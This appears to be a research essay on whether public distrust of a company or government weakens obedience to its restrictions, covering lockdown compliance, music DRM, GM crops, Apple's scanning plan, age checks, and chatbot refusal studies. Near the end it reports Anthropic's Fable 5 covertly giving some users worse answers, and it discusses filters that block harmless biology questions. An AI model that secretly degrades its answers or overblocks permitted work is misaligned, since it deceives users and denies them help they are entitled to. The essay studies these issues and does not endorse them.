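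Two comparisons suggest that the story caused the fall. People in Scotland and Wales, who rated their own devolved governments, showed no similar drop. People also didn't lose confidence in the health service or in their access to food and medicine, so they weren't just becoming gloomier about everything. Confidence in England had also fallen after the government announced on 10 May that it would start to lift the lockdown, but it had steadied by the time the newspapers published the story. By mid-June it had still not recovered.

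The evidence about behaviour is much weaker. Adherence to the guidelines was already declining before the story, and Fancourt and colleagues report only that the gap between England and the other two nations widened over the next three weeks. England was also relaxing its rules sooner, which could have widened the gap by itself. Smartphone data in *Has there been a "Cummings effect" on lockdown compliance?* (Calcea, 2020) showed a sharp rise in driving and walking while the story ran. But people in England had been allowed unlimited exercise since 13 May, and the story broke just before a bank holiday weekend. Calcea thought a causal link hard to prove.

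Researchers who reported their own surveys in The Conversation's *We asked people if they were breaking lockdown rules* were more confident. A few days before the revelations, 4.2% of about 1,000 people said they had broken the rules because they disagreed with them. On 27 May, 9% of a new sample of only 200 people said so. That is about 18 people, so the true rise could plausibly have been anywhere from under one percentage point to about nine. The researchers also acknowledged that people might just have become more willing to admit old breaches, which would not mean that disobedience had increased.

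Jackson, Bradford and colleagues (2020), in *Public compliance and COVID-19*, found signs that the Cummings affair led some people to distance less and others to distance more. In early June they surveyed a panel of just over 1,000 people in ten British cities. Nearly all had heard the story, and of those, 84% thought Cummings's actions were unjustified and 68% said they were angry about what he did. People who believed it was all right to bend the rules reported less social distancing, and this belief was strongly associated with thinking that people in power bend the rules too. But people who were angry with Cummings reported more distancing. They may have seen him as an "anti-role model" and taken care not to follow his example.

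These results are correlations from a single round of the survey. People who followed the rules strictly had more reason to be angry with someone who hadn't, so the anger may not have caused their compliance. Compliance also had little room to improve, since between 90% and 96% said they often or very often kept their distance from friends, neighbours, shoppers and others.

*Social norms, social identities and the COVID‐19 pandemic* offers an explanation for the split. People learn what is normal from those they see as members of their own group. Someone who identified with the government might take Cummings's journey as a sign that bending the rules was acceptable, while someone who saw the government as outsiders might conclude the opposite. On this view, a hypocritical leader's supporters are the most likely to copy him, and his fiercest critics may be the least likely.

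The affair might also have mattered less because most people had other reasons to obey. *Law and Compliance during COVID 19* found that the main ones in Britain were fear of other people's disapproval, a belief that breaking lockdown was morally wrong, and a general commitment to keeping the law. A government adviser's conduct might weaken these reasons but doesn't remove them. However, Jackson and colleagues found that the perceived legitimacy of the law predicted social distancing in June, though it had not predicted compliance with the stricter and simpler lockdown of April and May. They suggest that general attitudes to the law matter more when rules become complicated and people are unsure what the rules require.

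### Climate advocates who ignore their own advice

People often criticize climate researchers for flying to conferences about emissions. In 2016 Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber tested whether researchers' own carbon footprints affect people's willingness to take their advice. In two large online surveys, they showed each participant one of 18 descriptions of a researcher who recommended flying less, saving energy at home and using public transport. The researcher's carbon footprint differed between descriptions. Participants found a researcher with a large footprint much less credible, and those who found the researcher less credible reported weaker intentions to cut their own energy use. The effect was large even among participants who thought climate change was important.

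In 2019 the same three researchers reported three more surveys, in which people were also less likely to support the public policies a researcher recommended if that researcher had a large carbon footprint. The loss of support was much smaller if the researcher had since cut his or her emissions. This fits psychological evidence that people more readily forgive a hypocrite who has reformed.

The experiments by Attari and her colleagues are the best on the question, because participants had to consider doing what a hypocrite asked. However, they measured intentions rather than behaviour. It is easy to say in a survey that you won't fly less because a scientist flies too much, and someone who never meant to fly less may welcome the excuse.

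In the second study of *Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal*, 706 Americans read social media posts about politicians who had done something harmful to the climate, such as using private jets. Some of the politicians had also spoken up for climate protection. Participants blamed these politicians more than those who had said nothing, and felt more frustrated, angry and worried after reading about them.

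Participants then divided an imaginary $100 between an environmental charity, a group that denies climate change and a neutral charity, knowing the researchers would carry out one participant's choice with real money. Reading about hypocrisy had no detectable effect on how much they gave to the environmental charity. Their existing support for climate policy did predict their donations well, but the researchers didn't test whether hypocrisy changed that support.

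The two sets of findings don't necessarily conflict. In Attari's surveys, the hypocrite gave the advice, so rejecting the advice was also a way to reject him. The politicians in the later study weren't asking anyone to donate, and participants could condemn a politician without punishing a charity. Similarly, an AI user who thinks a developer is hypocritical might ignore its warnings but still care about the danger.

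Revealing hypocrisy may also have less effect when people already expected it. Jackson and colleagues found that 84% of their panel agreed that people in power bend the rules when they need to. *‘Follow the science’*, a study of trust in experts, cites a survey in six European countries in which people thought politicians were more likely than scientists to break Covid rules. Climate scientists therefore probably had more credibility to lose than politicians. Users who already see AI companies as ordinary, self-interested businesses may not change their behaviour much when they learn about the pirated books.

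### Rules on social media

Social media companies resemble AI developers more than police forces do, because they set rules for customers by contract and enforce many of them with software. In 2021 Tyler, Matthew Katsaros and colleagues reported that Facebook users who had broken the rules were less likely to do so again if they thought the company had handled their case fairly. This supports the view that procedural justice can matter outside government, but it is a correlation. Users who accept that they were in the wrong are probably more likely both to call the process fair and to behave better afterwards.

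Explanations seem to help even when a machine provides them. In a 2019 study of 32 million Reddit posts, Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert found that when moderators explained why they had removed a post, its author was less likely to have another post removed later. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from automated tools. Moderators choose when to explain removals, so communities that give reasons may differ in other ways from those that don't.

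In 2019, J. Nathan Matias reported a randomised test on Reddit's large science forum. Software randomly chose whether to display the community's rules at the top of each of 2,190 discussions. Displaying them raised the share of newcomers who followed the rules by more than 8 percentage points and increased the number of newcomers who took part by about 70%. The experiment measured people's behaviour, which few of the policing studies do. But it tested the effect of showing people the rules, not the effect of their respect for the rule-maker. Newcomers may have behaved better because they learned what was expected, or because the notice reminded them that moderators were watching.

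If the same holds for chatbots, some users who seem to be defying the rules don't understand them. A biologist who doesn't know what a filter blocks will trigger it repeatedly, even if she respects the company.

There is also a moral objection to relying on procedure. Thacher's critique *The limits of procedural justice* argues that tactics that help police win compliance need moral and legal scrutiny as well as evidence that they work. A courteous explanation can make people accept a bad rule. For instance, an AI company could persuade researchers to put up with an overcautious filter that it would do better to fix.

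### What carries over to AI companies

A chatbot user can't get past a classifier just by deciding to disobey, as a driver can with a speed limit. Her sense of duty to obey affects only whether she looks for a way around it. That duty matters more for rules that software enforces poorly, such as a ban on training a competing model on answers a customer has already saved.

AI users can also leave, which people who distrust their local police can rarely do. Distrust of a developer may therefore drive customers away without producing many violations. It could even make the developer's compliance figures look better, if the users most annoyed by the rules leave and those who never minded them stay. A company that looked only at its own logs would then underestimate the effect of its reputation.

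One of Nix's two explanations for why fair procedure matters applies well to AI. Few users can judge whether an answer about cell membranes would help somebody make a weapon, so they have reason to look for signs that the company decided carefully and honestly. The other explanation, that fair treatment shows people they belong, applies poorly. Police officers represent a society that the drivers they stop are part of, but chatbot users aren't members of Anthropic and can learn little about their place in any community from a polite refusal. Fair treatment had a modest effect on obedience even in policing, and its effect could well be smaller for AI.

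The content of the rule probably matters too. Nagin and Telep expect fairness to make little difference to laws against violence, which nearly everybody accepts. By the same reasoning, most people would obey a ban on making biological weapons even if they despised the company that wrote it, and fair treatment wouldn't change the minds of the few who want such weapons. Legitimacy matters more where the forbidden act seems harmless or the rule seems to serve the company, as with a ban on training rival models or a filter that blocks ordinary biology.

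Cummings had also broken the rules his government asked everyone else to follow. The closest parallel would be a developer caught ignoring its own safety policy, for example by secretly giving favoured customers a model without the safeguards. Among Anthropic's actual rules, the ban on distillation is the closest match. But the firms accused of distilling Claude had strong commercial reasons to do it, and nothing in this research suggests they would have treated a company with a cleaner record differently. The problem hardly arises for restrictions on developers, because the companies must obey those themselves.

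Small average effects can still matter for safety. If distrust led one user in a hundred to look for ways around a filter, nearly all of them would be harmless, but one might publish a working method that a dangerous person could then use. Rule-breaking also spreads. In the experiment in *Contagion and escalation of rule violations*, seeing others break a rule strongly increased rule-breaking, while seeing others follow it had little effect. The influence was stronger when the example came from someone socially close. *Why people follow rules* adds that more violations may make further violations seem more acceptable. A scientist is therefore probably more likely to start evading a filter because people in her laboratory do it than because of what she has read about the company's past.

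## What do earlier technology disputes show?

Studies of obedience to police and governments may be a poor guide to what happens when a distrusted company restricts a popular product, because police and governments don't have to win customers. Earlier technology disputes provide more direct but messier evidence. The table lists five in which people resisted or demanded a restriction partly because they distrusted a company or government involved.

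| Dispute | Restriction | Main complaint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded music, 1999–2009 | Record companies limited copying and sued file sharers | High prices, hidden software, lawsuits against fans | The companies ended mass lawsuits and unlocked their downloads |
| Genetically modified crops, from 1996 | Monsanto banned farmers from saving seed, and European governments restricted the crops | One company had too much control over food | Common in the Americas, rare in Europe |
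| Apple's photo scanning, 2021 | Apple planned to check users' photos for child abuse images | Apple had promised privacy, and governments could misuse the system | Apple dropped the plan |
| British age checks, 2025 | The law made websites check visitors' ages | Adults had to hand over personal data | The checks stayed |
| General Motors and Ralph Nader, 1966 | Congress set safety standards for cars | General Motors had investigated a critic's private life | The law passed without a vote against it |

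### Music copy protection and lawsuits

Napster, a service for swapping music files, appeared in 1999, and millions of Americans were soon downloading songs without paying. Record companies responded with digital rights management (DRM), software that limits how many copies a buyer can make or which devices will play a file. In September 2003 they also sued 261 listeners, and by 2008 they had sued, settled with or threatened at least 30,000 people, according to *RIAA v. The People* by EFF, a digital rights group that opposed the campaign.

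Listeners could easily call the record companies hypocrites. A year before the first lawsuits, the five largest record companies and three retailers had agreed to a $143 million settlement with most US states, which had accused them of keeping CD prices artificially high. The companies admitted no wrongdoing.

The lawsuits against music file sharers seem to have reduced sharing at first. Pew Research Center's *Sharp decline in music file swappers* reports that the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in spring 2003 to 14% that November and December. Some people may have stopped admitting it, but software on a panel of home computers also recorded fewer people running file-sharing programs in November 2003 than a year earlier. The declines ranged from 9% for BearShare to 59% for Grokster. *Impact of legal threats on online music sharing activity* (Bhattacharjee,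 Gopal and colleagues, 2006) tracked 2,056 users of the file-sharing network Kazaa without relying on self-reports. Sharing initially fell in response to the legal threats, but a wide selection of music remained available.

In *Why Were Millions of People Not Obeying the Law?*, Wingrove, Korpas and Weisz (2011) examined whether people who disliked the music industry pirated more. They surveyed 172 American students in late 2003 and early 2004, while the lawsuits were in the news. The students read about someone who shoplifted a CD, downloaded music illegally, or downloaded it and shared it, and then reported their own downloading. Fear of punishment, moral beliefs and a general sense of duty to obey the law had the strongest links with how much they downloaded, while respect for the music industry had the weakest. The study therefore found little sign that distrust of the rule-maker matters.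 Its sample was small and mostly white women, but it is the nearest thing to a direct test of that question in the music dispute.

The finding about punishment may not hold in other periods. In a British study of almost 1,400 consumers, the perceived benefits of unlawful file sharing predicted who did it, but the perceived legal risk did not (Lancaster University, 2016). The threat was probably more vivid to American students in 2003, who had been reading about people their own age being sued.

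Feeling overcharged is more clearly linked to piracy than disrespect for the industry is. For *Digital piracy and the perception of price fairness*, Kukla-Gryz, Tyrowicz and Krawczyk (2020) surveyed customers of Poland's largest online ebook shop and received 1,055 complete answers. They asked customers what they had paid for the last novel they bought, what price would have been fair, the most they would have paid, and what they would have chosen to pay if the shop had let them decide. Customers who had paid more than the price they considered fair were more likely to report getting ebooks from unauthorised sources, and the same was true of those who had paid more than either of the other two amounts.

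People might lie about piracy, so the researchers told half the customers that truthful answers would improve their chance of a prize. The scoring method rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted, which gives people a reason to be honest even when nobody can check. About 24% of customers admitted to piracy with or without this incentive.

Kukla-Gryz and colleagues acknowledge that they found only a correlation between thinking books overpriced and getting them free. The effect may run the other way, because people who often get books free may come to think any price too high. The researchers had expected the link to depend on people's moral views, but found no clear sign that it did. Resenting a high price also differs from resenting hypocrisy. An AI user who resents paying for a blocked request has something in common with the Polish readers, but one who resents the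 company for using pirated books may not.

In 2005 Sony BMG, then one of the four major record companies, gave listeners a much better reason for distrust. Some of its CDs installed copy protection on customers' computers and used a rootkit to hide it from them. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, said that the software exposed computers to attack, was unreasonably hard to remove, and reported people's listening habits so that the company could send them advertising. Programmers also found that the software, which was meant to stop people copying Sony BMG's music, contained code that seemed to be copied from other people's programs in breach of their licences. Princeton CITP's *Does Sony's Copy Protection Infringe Copyrights?* (2005) explained that Sony BMG could be liable even if it didn't know about the copied code because a contractor had supplied the software.

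Halderman and Felten's *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode* describes how the uproar led to class-action lawsuits and the recall of millions of discs. In its 2007 settlement with the FTC, Sony BMG agreed to label its discs clearly, ask for consent before installing anything, and pay up to $150 for damage to a customer's computer. In a passage quoted by Boing Boing (2007), Mulligan and Perzanowski's *The Magnificence of the Disaster* found that potential buyers who knew about the hidden software "steered clear" of the discs. This is weak evidence of moral protest, because buyers could have avoided the discs just to protect their computers.

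Lawsuits may also have lost the music industry paying customers. *Did the RIAA's Prosecution of Music Piracy Impact Music Sales?* (Mitchell, Scott and Brown, 2018) compared monthly US album sales over two decades with the number of news stories about the lawsuits. Sales fell when there was more coverage, but the number of lawsuits filed made no difference, and the paper concluded that the campaign had backfired. But it counted only albums. Apple's iTunes store had begun selling single songs about four months before the first lawsuits, so a customer who bought two songs instead of an album would appear in the data as a lost sale.

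The best evidence about what happens when a company lifts a restriction comes from Zhang (2014), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*. The record company EMI removed DRM from its whole catalogue in April 2007, to the surprise of its rivals, who did not fully follow until April 2009. Zhang compared EMI's albums with the other companies' during those two years, using a sample of 5,864 albums by 634 artists. In simplified form, she estimated:

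log(sales + 1) = β × (EMI album after April 2007) + album effect + month effect + other controls

The album effect accounts for some albums always selling better than others, and the month effect for changes that hit every company at once. The coefficient β then measures how much more EMI's sales changed than its rivals' did, and e^β − 1 converts it to a percentage. Removing DRM raised digital sales by about 10% overall and by 30% for lower-selling albums, but did not raise them for best-sellers.

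Buyers might have been rewarding EMI for treating them fairly, though Zhang did not test this. If that were the main reason sales rose, EMI's best-selling albums should have sold more too. Zhang thinks people discovered unfamiliar music because friends could share it. To check, she looked at albums that some EMI artists had made for other companies, which were still locked. The lower-selling albums in this group also sold more, which is hard to explain as gratitude to EMI.

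Music listeners therefore seem to have cared more about price, convenience and the risk of being caught than about the industry's character. Record companies ended their mass lawsuits in late 2008. Today's streaming services also copy-protect their songs, often more strictly than downloads were protected in 2003, but few subscribers complain because they can hear nearly everything they want. By analogy, a biologist whose question an AI filter blocks will probably care more about getting an answer than about whether the developer apologizes to authors. But listeners may have complained about the industry partly to excuse pirating music they wanted for free, so it is hard to know how sincere their complaints were.

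### Monsanto and genetically modified crops

In 1996 Monsanto, an American chemical company, began selling soybeans that could survive its weedkiller. Farmers had to promise not to save seed from the harvest for replanting. The rule resembles an AI developer's ban on distillation, because a customer can use a model's outputs to train a similar model, much as a farmer can grow a new crop from saved seed. Monsanto had a stronger legal position than an AI developer because it held patents on the soybeans. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the company against an Indiana farmer who had replanted them.

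Critics saw Monsanto as a bully with a bad record. It had manufactured the defoliant Agent Orange and PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, and by its own count it sued about 145 American farmers over saved seed. Some also accused the industry of taking plant varieties without asking. In 2011 India's biodiversity authority said it would take legal action because Monsanto's Indian partner and others had used local varieties without permission to develop a genetically modified aubergine. Authors make a similar complaint about the use of their work to train AI.

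American farmers mostly bought genetically modified seed anyway, and modified varieties now cover more than 90% of US soybean, maize and cotton land. European shoppers had little chance to choose, because supermarkets removed modified ingredients in 1999 and the European Union stopped approving new modified crops for several years. Before that, two British supermarket chains had sold a clearly labelled purée made from modified tomatoes. The purée, made by Zeneca rather than Monsanto, was cheaper than the ordinary kind and sold well until the controversy of 1999.

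The psychologist Michael Siegrist proposed the standard account of how trust affects acceptance in *The Influence of Trust and Perceptions of Risks and Benefits* (2000). Most people can't assess the risks of gene technology for themselves, so they rely on whether they trust the institutions that use it. In his model, perceived benefits and risks determine whether people accept the technology, and trust affects acceptance only by making them see more benefit and less risk. The model fitted survey answers from about 1,000 people in Switzerland well.

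The total effect of trust in such a model is the sum of two routes:

(trust → benefit) × (benefit → acceptance) + (trust → risk) × (risk → acceptance)

Suppose, for illustration, that the two links through perceived benefit are 0.5 and 0.6, and the two through perceived risk are −0.4 and −0.3. Multiplying the links on each path and adding the results gives a total effect of 0.30 + 0.12 = 0.42. The risk path is positive because it multiplies two negative links. Most of the effect in this example runs through perceived benefit, so a distrusted company that talked only about safety would address the smaller part of its problem.

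A single survey can't show whether distrust of a company causes opposition to its products or results from it. In 2005 the British researchers Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon argued that people's general feeling about genetically modified food shapes both how risky they think it is and whom they trust. If so, opposition to Monsanto's products would partly explain its reputation. Trust may hardly matter to some opponents. In a 2016 American study by Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin, about seven in ten opponents of modified food said it should be banned however small the risks and however great the benefits.

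Monsanto came to think that its manner had done harm. Its chief executive, Robert Shapiro, admitted to a Greenpeace conference in 1999 that people had seen its enthusiasm as arrogance. Bayer dropped the Monsanto name when it bought the company in 2018. But Monsanto's conduct doesn't explain all the opposition to genetically modified crops. British consumers had other reasons to be nervous in the late 1990s, since ministers had assured them that beef was safe before the government acknowledged in 1996 that mad cow disease had probably infected people. And in 2013, protesters in the Philippines destroyed a trial field of Golden Rice, a vitamin-enriched variety that public researchers had developed for poor farmers.

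Siegrist's model is about acceptance of a technology, so it can't be applied directly to acceptance of restrictions on one. Under the model, people who distrust AI developers will think AI is riskier and less useful, which should make them more supportive of laws that bind developers. But distrust could make them less willing to accept a developer's own filter, if they doubt that it protects anyone and suspect that it serves the company.

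It is also unclear whether the model applies to AI. Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 Americans in June 2018 and asked how much they trusted companies, government bodies and other organisations to develop and manage AI. Trust in none of them predicted support for developing AI, in contrast to the earlier findings on modified food and nanotechnology. Zhang and Dafoe had not planned this analysis in advance, and each person rated only some of the organisations. The survey also took place more than four years before ChatGPT, when most people had no personal reason to trust or distrust an AI company.

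### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to the iCloud storage service. Hardly anyone objected to the aim. The phone would turn each photo into a hash, a short code that stays the same if someone resizes the picture. It would then compare that hash with the hashes of images that child protection organisations had already identified. Apple would learn nothing about a user's photos until about 30 of them matched. An employee would then look at those images and, if the matches were real, report the account.

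Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging any given account in a year at less than one in a trillion. It assumed that the system would wrongly match at most one innocent photo in a million, so someone with 100,000 photos would expect at most 0.1 false matches, far below the threshold of 30. This calculation covered accidental matches but not deliberately created ones. Within two weeks, programmers had extracted a version of the hashing software from existing iPhones and made harmless pictures with matching codes.

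Most critics were less worried about accuracy than about the risk that a government would order Apple to add other pictures, such as political posters, to the list. Users would have no way of knowing. Two Princeton researchers, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer, had built a similar system and warned in the Washington Post that the technology was dangerous for this reason. More than 90 civil society groups asked Apple to abandon the plan. Critics could also call the scanning a broken promise, because Apple had put up a billboard in 2019 with the slogan "What happens on your iPhone, stays on your iPhone".

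Apple's sales figures show no sign that customers left. iPhone revenue in the quarter that included the announcement was 47% higher than a year earlier, partly because the previous year's new model had come out late. Apple still postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022, giving way to a fairly small number of informed critics, including some of its own employees. It kept a related feature that warns children about nude images in messages, but removed the part that would have notified parents of younger children.

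Dropping the scan also had drawbacks. In 2024 a woman whose childhood abuse had been photographed sued Apple on behalf of thousands of other victims, arguing that it had designed a way to find such images and then failed to use it. People harmed by the lack of a restriction often get less attention than people annoyed by it, and they had little part in the 2021 argument.

Apple's case is a useful comparison for AI filters because Apple and Anthropic treated errors in opposite ways. Apple set a high threshold because a false report could have brought the police to an innocent user's door. Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless biology questions, and a user blocked by mistake usually loses time and money. Better accuracy would answer much of the complaint about the biology filter, but it would not have satisfied Apple's critics. Nor would it satisfy an AI user who fears that a company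 scanning for weapons today will scan for something else later. That user would want a limit on what the company can add to its list of things to scan for, and some way for outsiders to check the list.

### Age checks in Britain

Britain's Online Safety Act requires websites that carry pornography, or material encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, to keep children away from it. From 25 July 2025 visitors had to show they were adults, for example by letting software estimate their age from a photo of their face or uploading an identity document. Some objected to giving sensitive data to companies they had never heard of. Others complained that sites were hiding harmless material, including discussion groups for people trying to give up alcohol. The worry about data looked more reasonable in October, when the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained photos of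 about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor.

Many people avoided the checks with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. The company Proton reported that British sign-ups to its VPN had risen by more than 1,400% within hours. Such percentages are large because few people sign up in an ordinary hour. The regulator, Ofcom, later estimated that about 650,000 people used VPN apps each day before the checks, more than 1.4 million at the peak in August, and about 900,000 by November. Even at the peak, the extra users came to less than 2% of British adults, and some of them were probably not trying to avoid an age check.

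Support was much more widespread than evasion. In a YouGov poll taken soon after the checks began, 69% of people were in favour, down from about 80% beforehand. Experiencing the checks, or reading about them, may have put some people off. Only about a quarter thought the checks would be effective. More than 500,000 people signed a petition to repeal the Act, but the government refused to do so. By early 2026, ministers were considering limits on children's use of VPNs.

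The two sets of figures are compatible. Someone can tell a pollster that he wants age checks for children and still use a VPN to avoid uploading his own passport. The people who encountered the checks most often were also a minority with strong reasons to get around them. An AI developer could easily misread similar evidence in either direction, by treating a popular method of tricking its filter as proof that the public rejects the rule, or a favorable poll as proof that users will put up with it.

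It is harder to say whether the checks worked. Pornhub's owner told the BBC in October that the site's British traffic had fallen by 77%. The company opposed the law and had an interest in saying that users had gone to sites that ignored it. Visitors who used a VPN also no longer counted as British.

An age check that some people evade can still do some good, since a twelve-year-old who would have come across pornography by accident may not bother to look for a way around it. But a filter against biological weapons has to stop the few people who try hardest to get past it, and other users' acceptance of the filter does little to stop them. AI users can also avoid restrictions by switching to an open-weight model, much as people use VPNs to avoid age checks.

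### General Motors and Ralph Nader

In November 1965 Ralph Nader, an American lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused car makers of neglecting safety. Its first chapter attacked the Chevrolet Corvair, a General Motors car that he said was prone to dangerous skids. General Motors had private detectives investigate him. The detectives pretended to be doing a job background check and asked people who knew him about his politics, his sex life and whether he disliked Jews. After journalists uncovered the investigation in March 1966, the company's president, James Roche, apologised to Nader at a televised Senate hearing.

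Six months later President Johnson signed a law that gave the federal government power over the design of cars. The bill had passed 76–0 in the Senate and 371–0 in the House. Nader sued General Motors for invading his privacy, settled for $425,000, and spent the money on more campaigning.

The scandal over General Motors' detectives probably helped turn a weak car safety bill into a stronger one, but the push for a law had begun earlier. Senators had been holding hearings on car safety since 1965, and Johnson asked Congress for a bill a week before General Motors admitted to investigating Nader. Johnson's draft only allowed the government to set safety standards, while the final law required it to. The scandal made Nader famous and made it embarrassing for politicians to side with the industry.

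The scandal was not evidence that Nader was right about the Corvair, and a 1972 federal study concluded that the early models handled no worse than comparable cars. The general case for safety standards was much stronger than his most famous example, but people who had come to despise General Motors had little reason to judge the two separately. People who distrust AI developers could make the same mistake and support a poorly designed law because it punishes those companies.

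Drivers were less enthusiastic about safety rules that applied to them. Under federal rules, most new cars of the 1974 model year would not start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Many owners disconnected the device, and Congress abolished the requirement in October 1974. The benefits were at least as clear as those of a padded dashboard, but drivers faced the restriction every time they got into the car. Anger at General Motors, which had helped pass the 1966 safety law, did not help the seat-belt rule.

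General Motors' attempt to discredit someone for warning about danger is the clearest historical case of a company's misconduct strengthening a safety restriction. Unlike unlicensed training, that misconduct was directly connected with the safety question. A developer that did the same to an AI safety researcher would be a much closer parallel than one that trained on pirated books.

### Restrictions that met little resistance

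These disputes are well known because people fought over them. Restrictions that everyone accepted are rarely written about, so the well-known disputes are a poor sample for judging whether distrust causes resistance. Suppose companies introduce 200 restrictions, people distrust the company behind 120 of them from the start, and 5% of the restrictions provoke a backlash whether or not people trust the company. Ten restrictions would then provoke a backlash, about six of them from distrusted companies. Someone who studied only those ten would find distrust in most of them and might well blame it for the backlash, even though distrust had no effect in this invented example.

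Many companies have got their way despite public distrust. In 2001 a US appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly. A few months later Microsoft released Windows XP, which customers had to activate, tying each copy to a particular computer. People complained, but Windows XP became one of the most widely used operating systems in the world. Most buyers had no practical alternative, so their acceptance is weak evidence that they thought the rule was fair.

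Facebook is an even better comparison, because it scanned for the same images that Apple did. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents rated Facebook the least trustworthy organisation in their survey. Yet it had been checking photos on its servers against lists of known child abuse images since 2011, with little public protest. In 2021 it sent about 22 million reports to the American centre that collects them, while Apple sent 160. Apple met more resistance despite being more trusted, perhaps because it had promised more privacy and wanted to check photos on a device that people regard as their own.

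In 2017 Netflix posted on Twitter that "Love is sharing a password", but in 2023 it began charging American and British customers who shared their accounts with other households. People circulated the old post to mock the company's hypocrisy, and many threatened to cancel. Netflix still gained nearly 30 million subscribers that year. Some came for a cheaper version with advertisements, and the company might have grown faster without the bad publicity, but the mockery did not prevent people from complying.

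Netflix's customers knew the company wanted more money, and they could decide whether the programmes were worth the price without believing anything it said about the public good. An AI developer that blocks a question for safety's sake asks users to believe in a danger they usually can't see, so a reputation for hypocrisy may hurt it more than it would have hurt Netflix.

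## How do users react when an AI system refuses or limits a request?

Researchers have mainly studied the wording of chatbot refusals. Their experiments show fairly clearly that people dislike refusals, but find some much less annoying than others. The experiments are less informative about whether people mind refusals more when they distrust the company behind the chatbot. Better evidence on that comes from a dispute in June 2026, when Anthropic released a model designed to give some users worse answers without telling them.

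### Experiments on refusals

In 2025 Stefan Pasch measured users' dislike of refusals using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two anonymous models and pick the better reply. Across nearly 50,000 pairs of replies, users preferred a refusal on ethical grounds only about a quarter as often as an ordinary answer. Refusals did better when the request was for something plainly illegal, so many voters probably accepted some limits. But people visit the site to see what chatbots can do, so their votes may exaggerate how much ordinary users mind refusals.

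A year earlier, Joel Wester and colleagues had compared several styles of denial, including a short refusal without a reason and one that redirected the user. According to the summary in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than informative ones.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked whether a user's reason for asking changes how a refusal feels. Each of the 480 people they recruited online rated eight exchanges, two with each of four chatbots. The chatbots covered offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information and privacy. Before each exchange, participants read a motive for asking a neutral question. Someone asking for classic jokes, for example, might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to use against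 a group of people. The chatbot then refused flatly, refused with a reason, offered related information instead, gave a vague partial answer, or answered in full.

The motive made almost no difference to the ratings. Participants preferred full answers even when they were playing someone with bad intentions, which is worrying for safety. The best predictor of every rating was how well the reply matched what the participant had expected. Participants reported that match in the same survey as their satisfaction, so a strong link between the two is not surprising. Among the refusals, vague partial answers did best, cutting negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. Zheng and colleagues tested nine language models and found that they rarely gave partial answers by default. Users' satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to which requests a filter should block, though it may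 help a developer decide how to word the refusal.

Many models also moralise when they refuse. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and used another model to classify the replies. Most of the models usually justified a refusal by calling the request harmful or wrong, rather than by citing the developer's rules or a lack of ability. The study did not measure users' reactions, and a harmless question might get a milder reply. But a refusal that condemns the user is a form of blame, and hypocrisy undermines a speaker's standing to blame others much more than its authority to set rules. A scientist who wouldn't mind being told "our rules don't allow this" might therefore resent a moral lecture from a company that kept a library of pirated books.

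To study how people react to repeated refusals, Nahar and colleagues randomly assigned 599 people to five groups. One group used a system that never refused, and the other four met few or many refusals, with or without explanations. Each person rated 18 exchanges, which included correct answers and deliberately false ones. People were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false answers, and least with refusals, even though they recognised the false answers as less accurate. Explanations made refusals more satisfying when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. Refusals also didn't lead people to think the system's other answers were more accurate than those of the system that never refused.

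These refusals came from uncertainty, not safety concerns. The questions were about general knowledge, and the explanation was that the system had found too little or conflicting information. People might resent a refusal more when the system could answer, or they might respect it if they can see the danger in answering.

If the finding about frequency carries over to safety filters, explanations will mostly help users who are rarely blocked and so need them least. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they blocked almost all biology requests. A programmer who occasionally sees a notice might accept the reason, but a biologist would see the same notice throughout the day.

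### What participants knew about the developer

Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Nahar and colleagues varied what participants knew about the developer. Wester's experiment was about the style of the denial, and Chatbot Arena hides the models' names until after the vote. These results therefore can't show whether someone who knows about the pirated books finds a refusal harder to accept.

A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could tell half the participants about the books and the other half something neutral about the company, then show everyone the same refusal. A common rule of thumb is that an experiment needs about 16 ÷ d² people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. With 599 people split into two groups, d is about 0.23, roughly half the effect that O'Connor and colleagues found when they measured how hypocritical people seemed.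 The effect on accepting a refusal could easily be smaller, since a user can think badly of a company and still not mind its filter. The test might therefore need a few thousand people.

### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The model's filters for biology, cybersecurity and distillation openly passed flagged requests to a weaker model. But according to one paragraph of the card, Fable 5 would still answer requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips, but would give worse answers without users knowing.

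Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, quoted the passage the next day. Anthropic said it could weaken an answer by altering the prompt before the model processed it, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it ran, or retraining a small set of its weights. Willison believed that Anthropic had never before announced silent interventions like these.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could be large. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations used Claude as much as the average customer, Anthropic would be weakening Claude's responses to about 30% of their requests. If they used it ten times as much, the share would be 3%.

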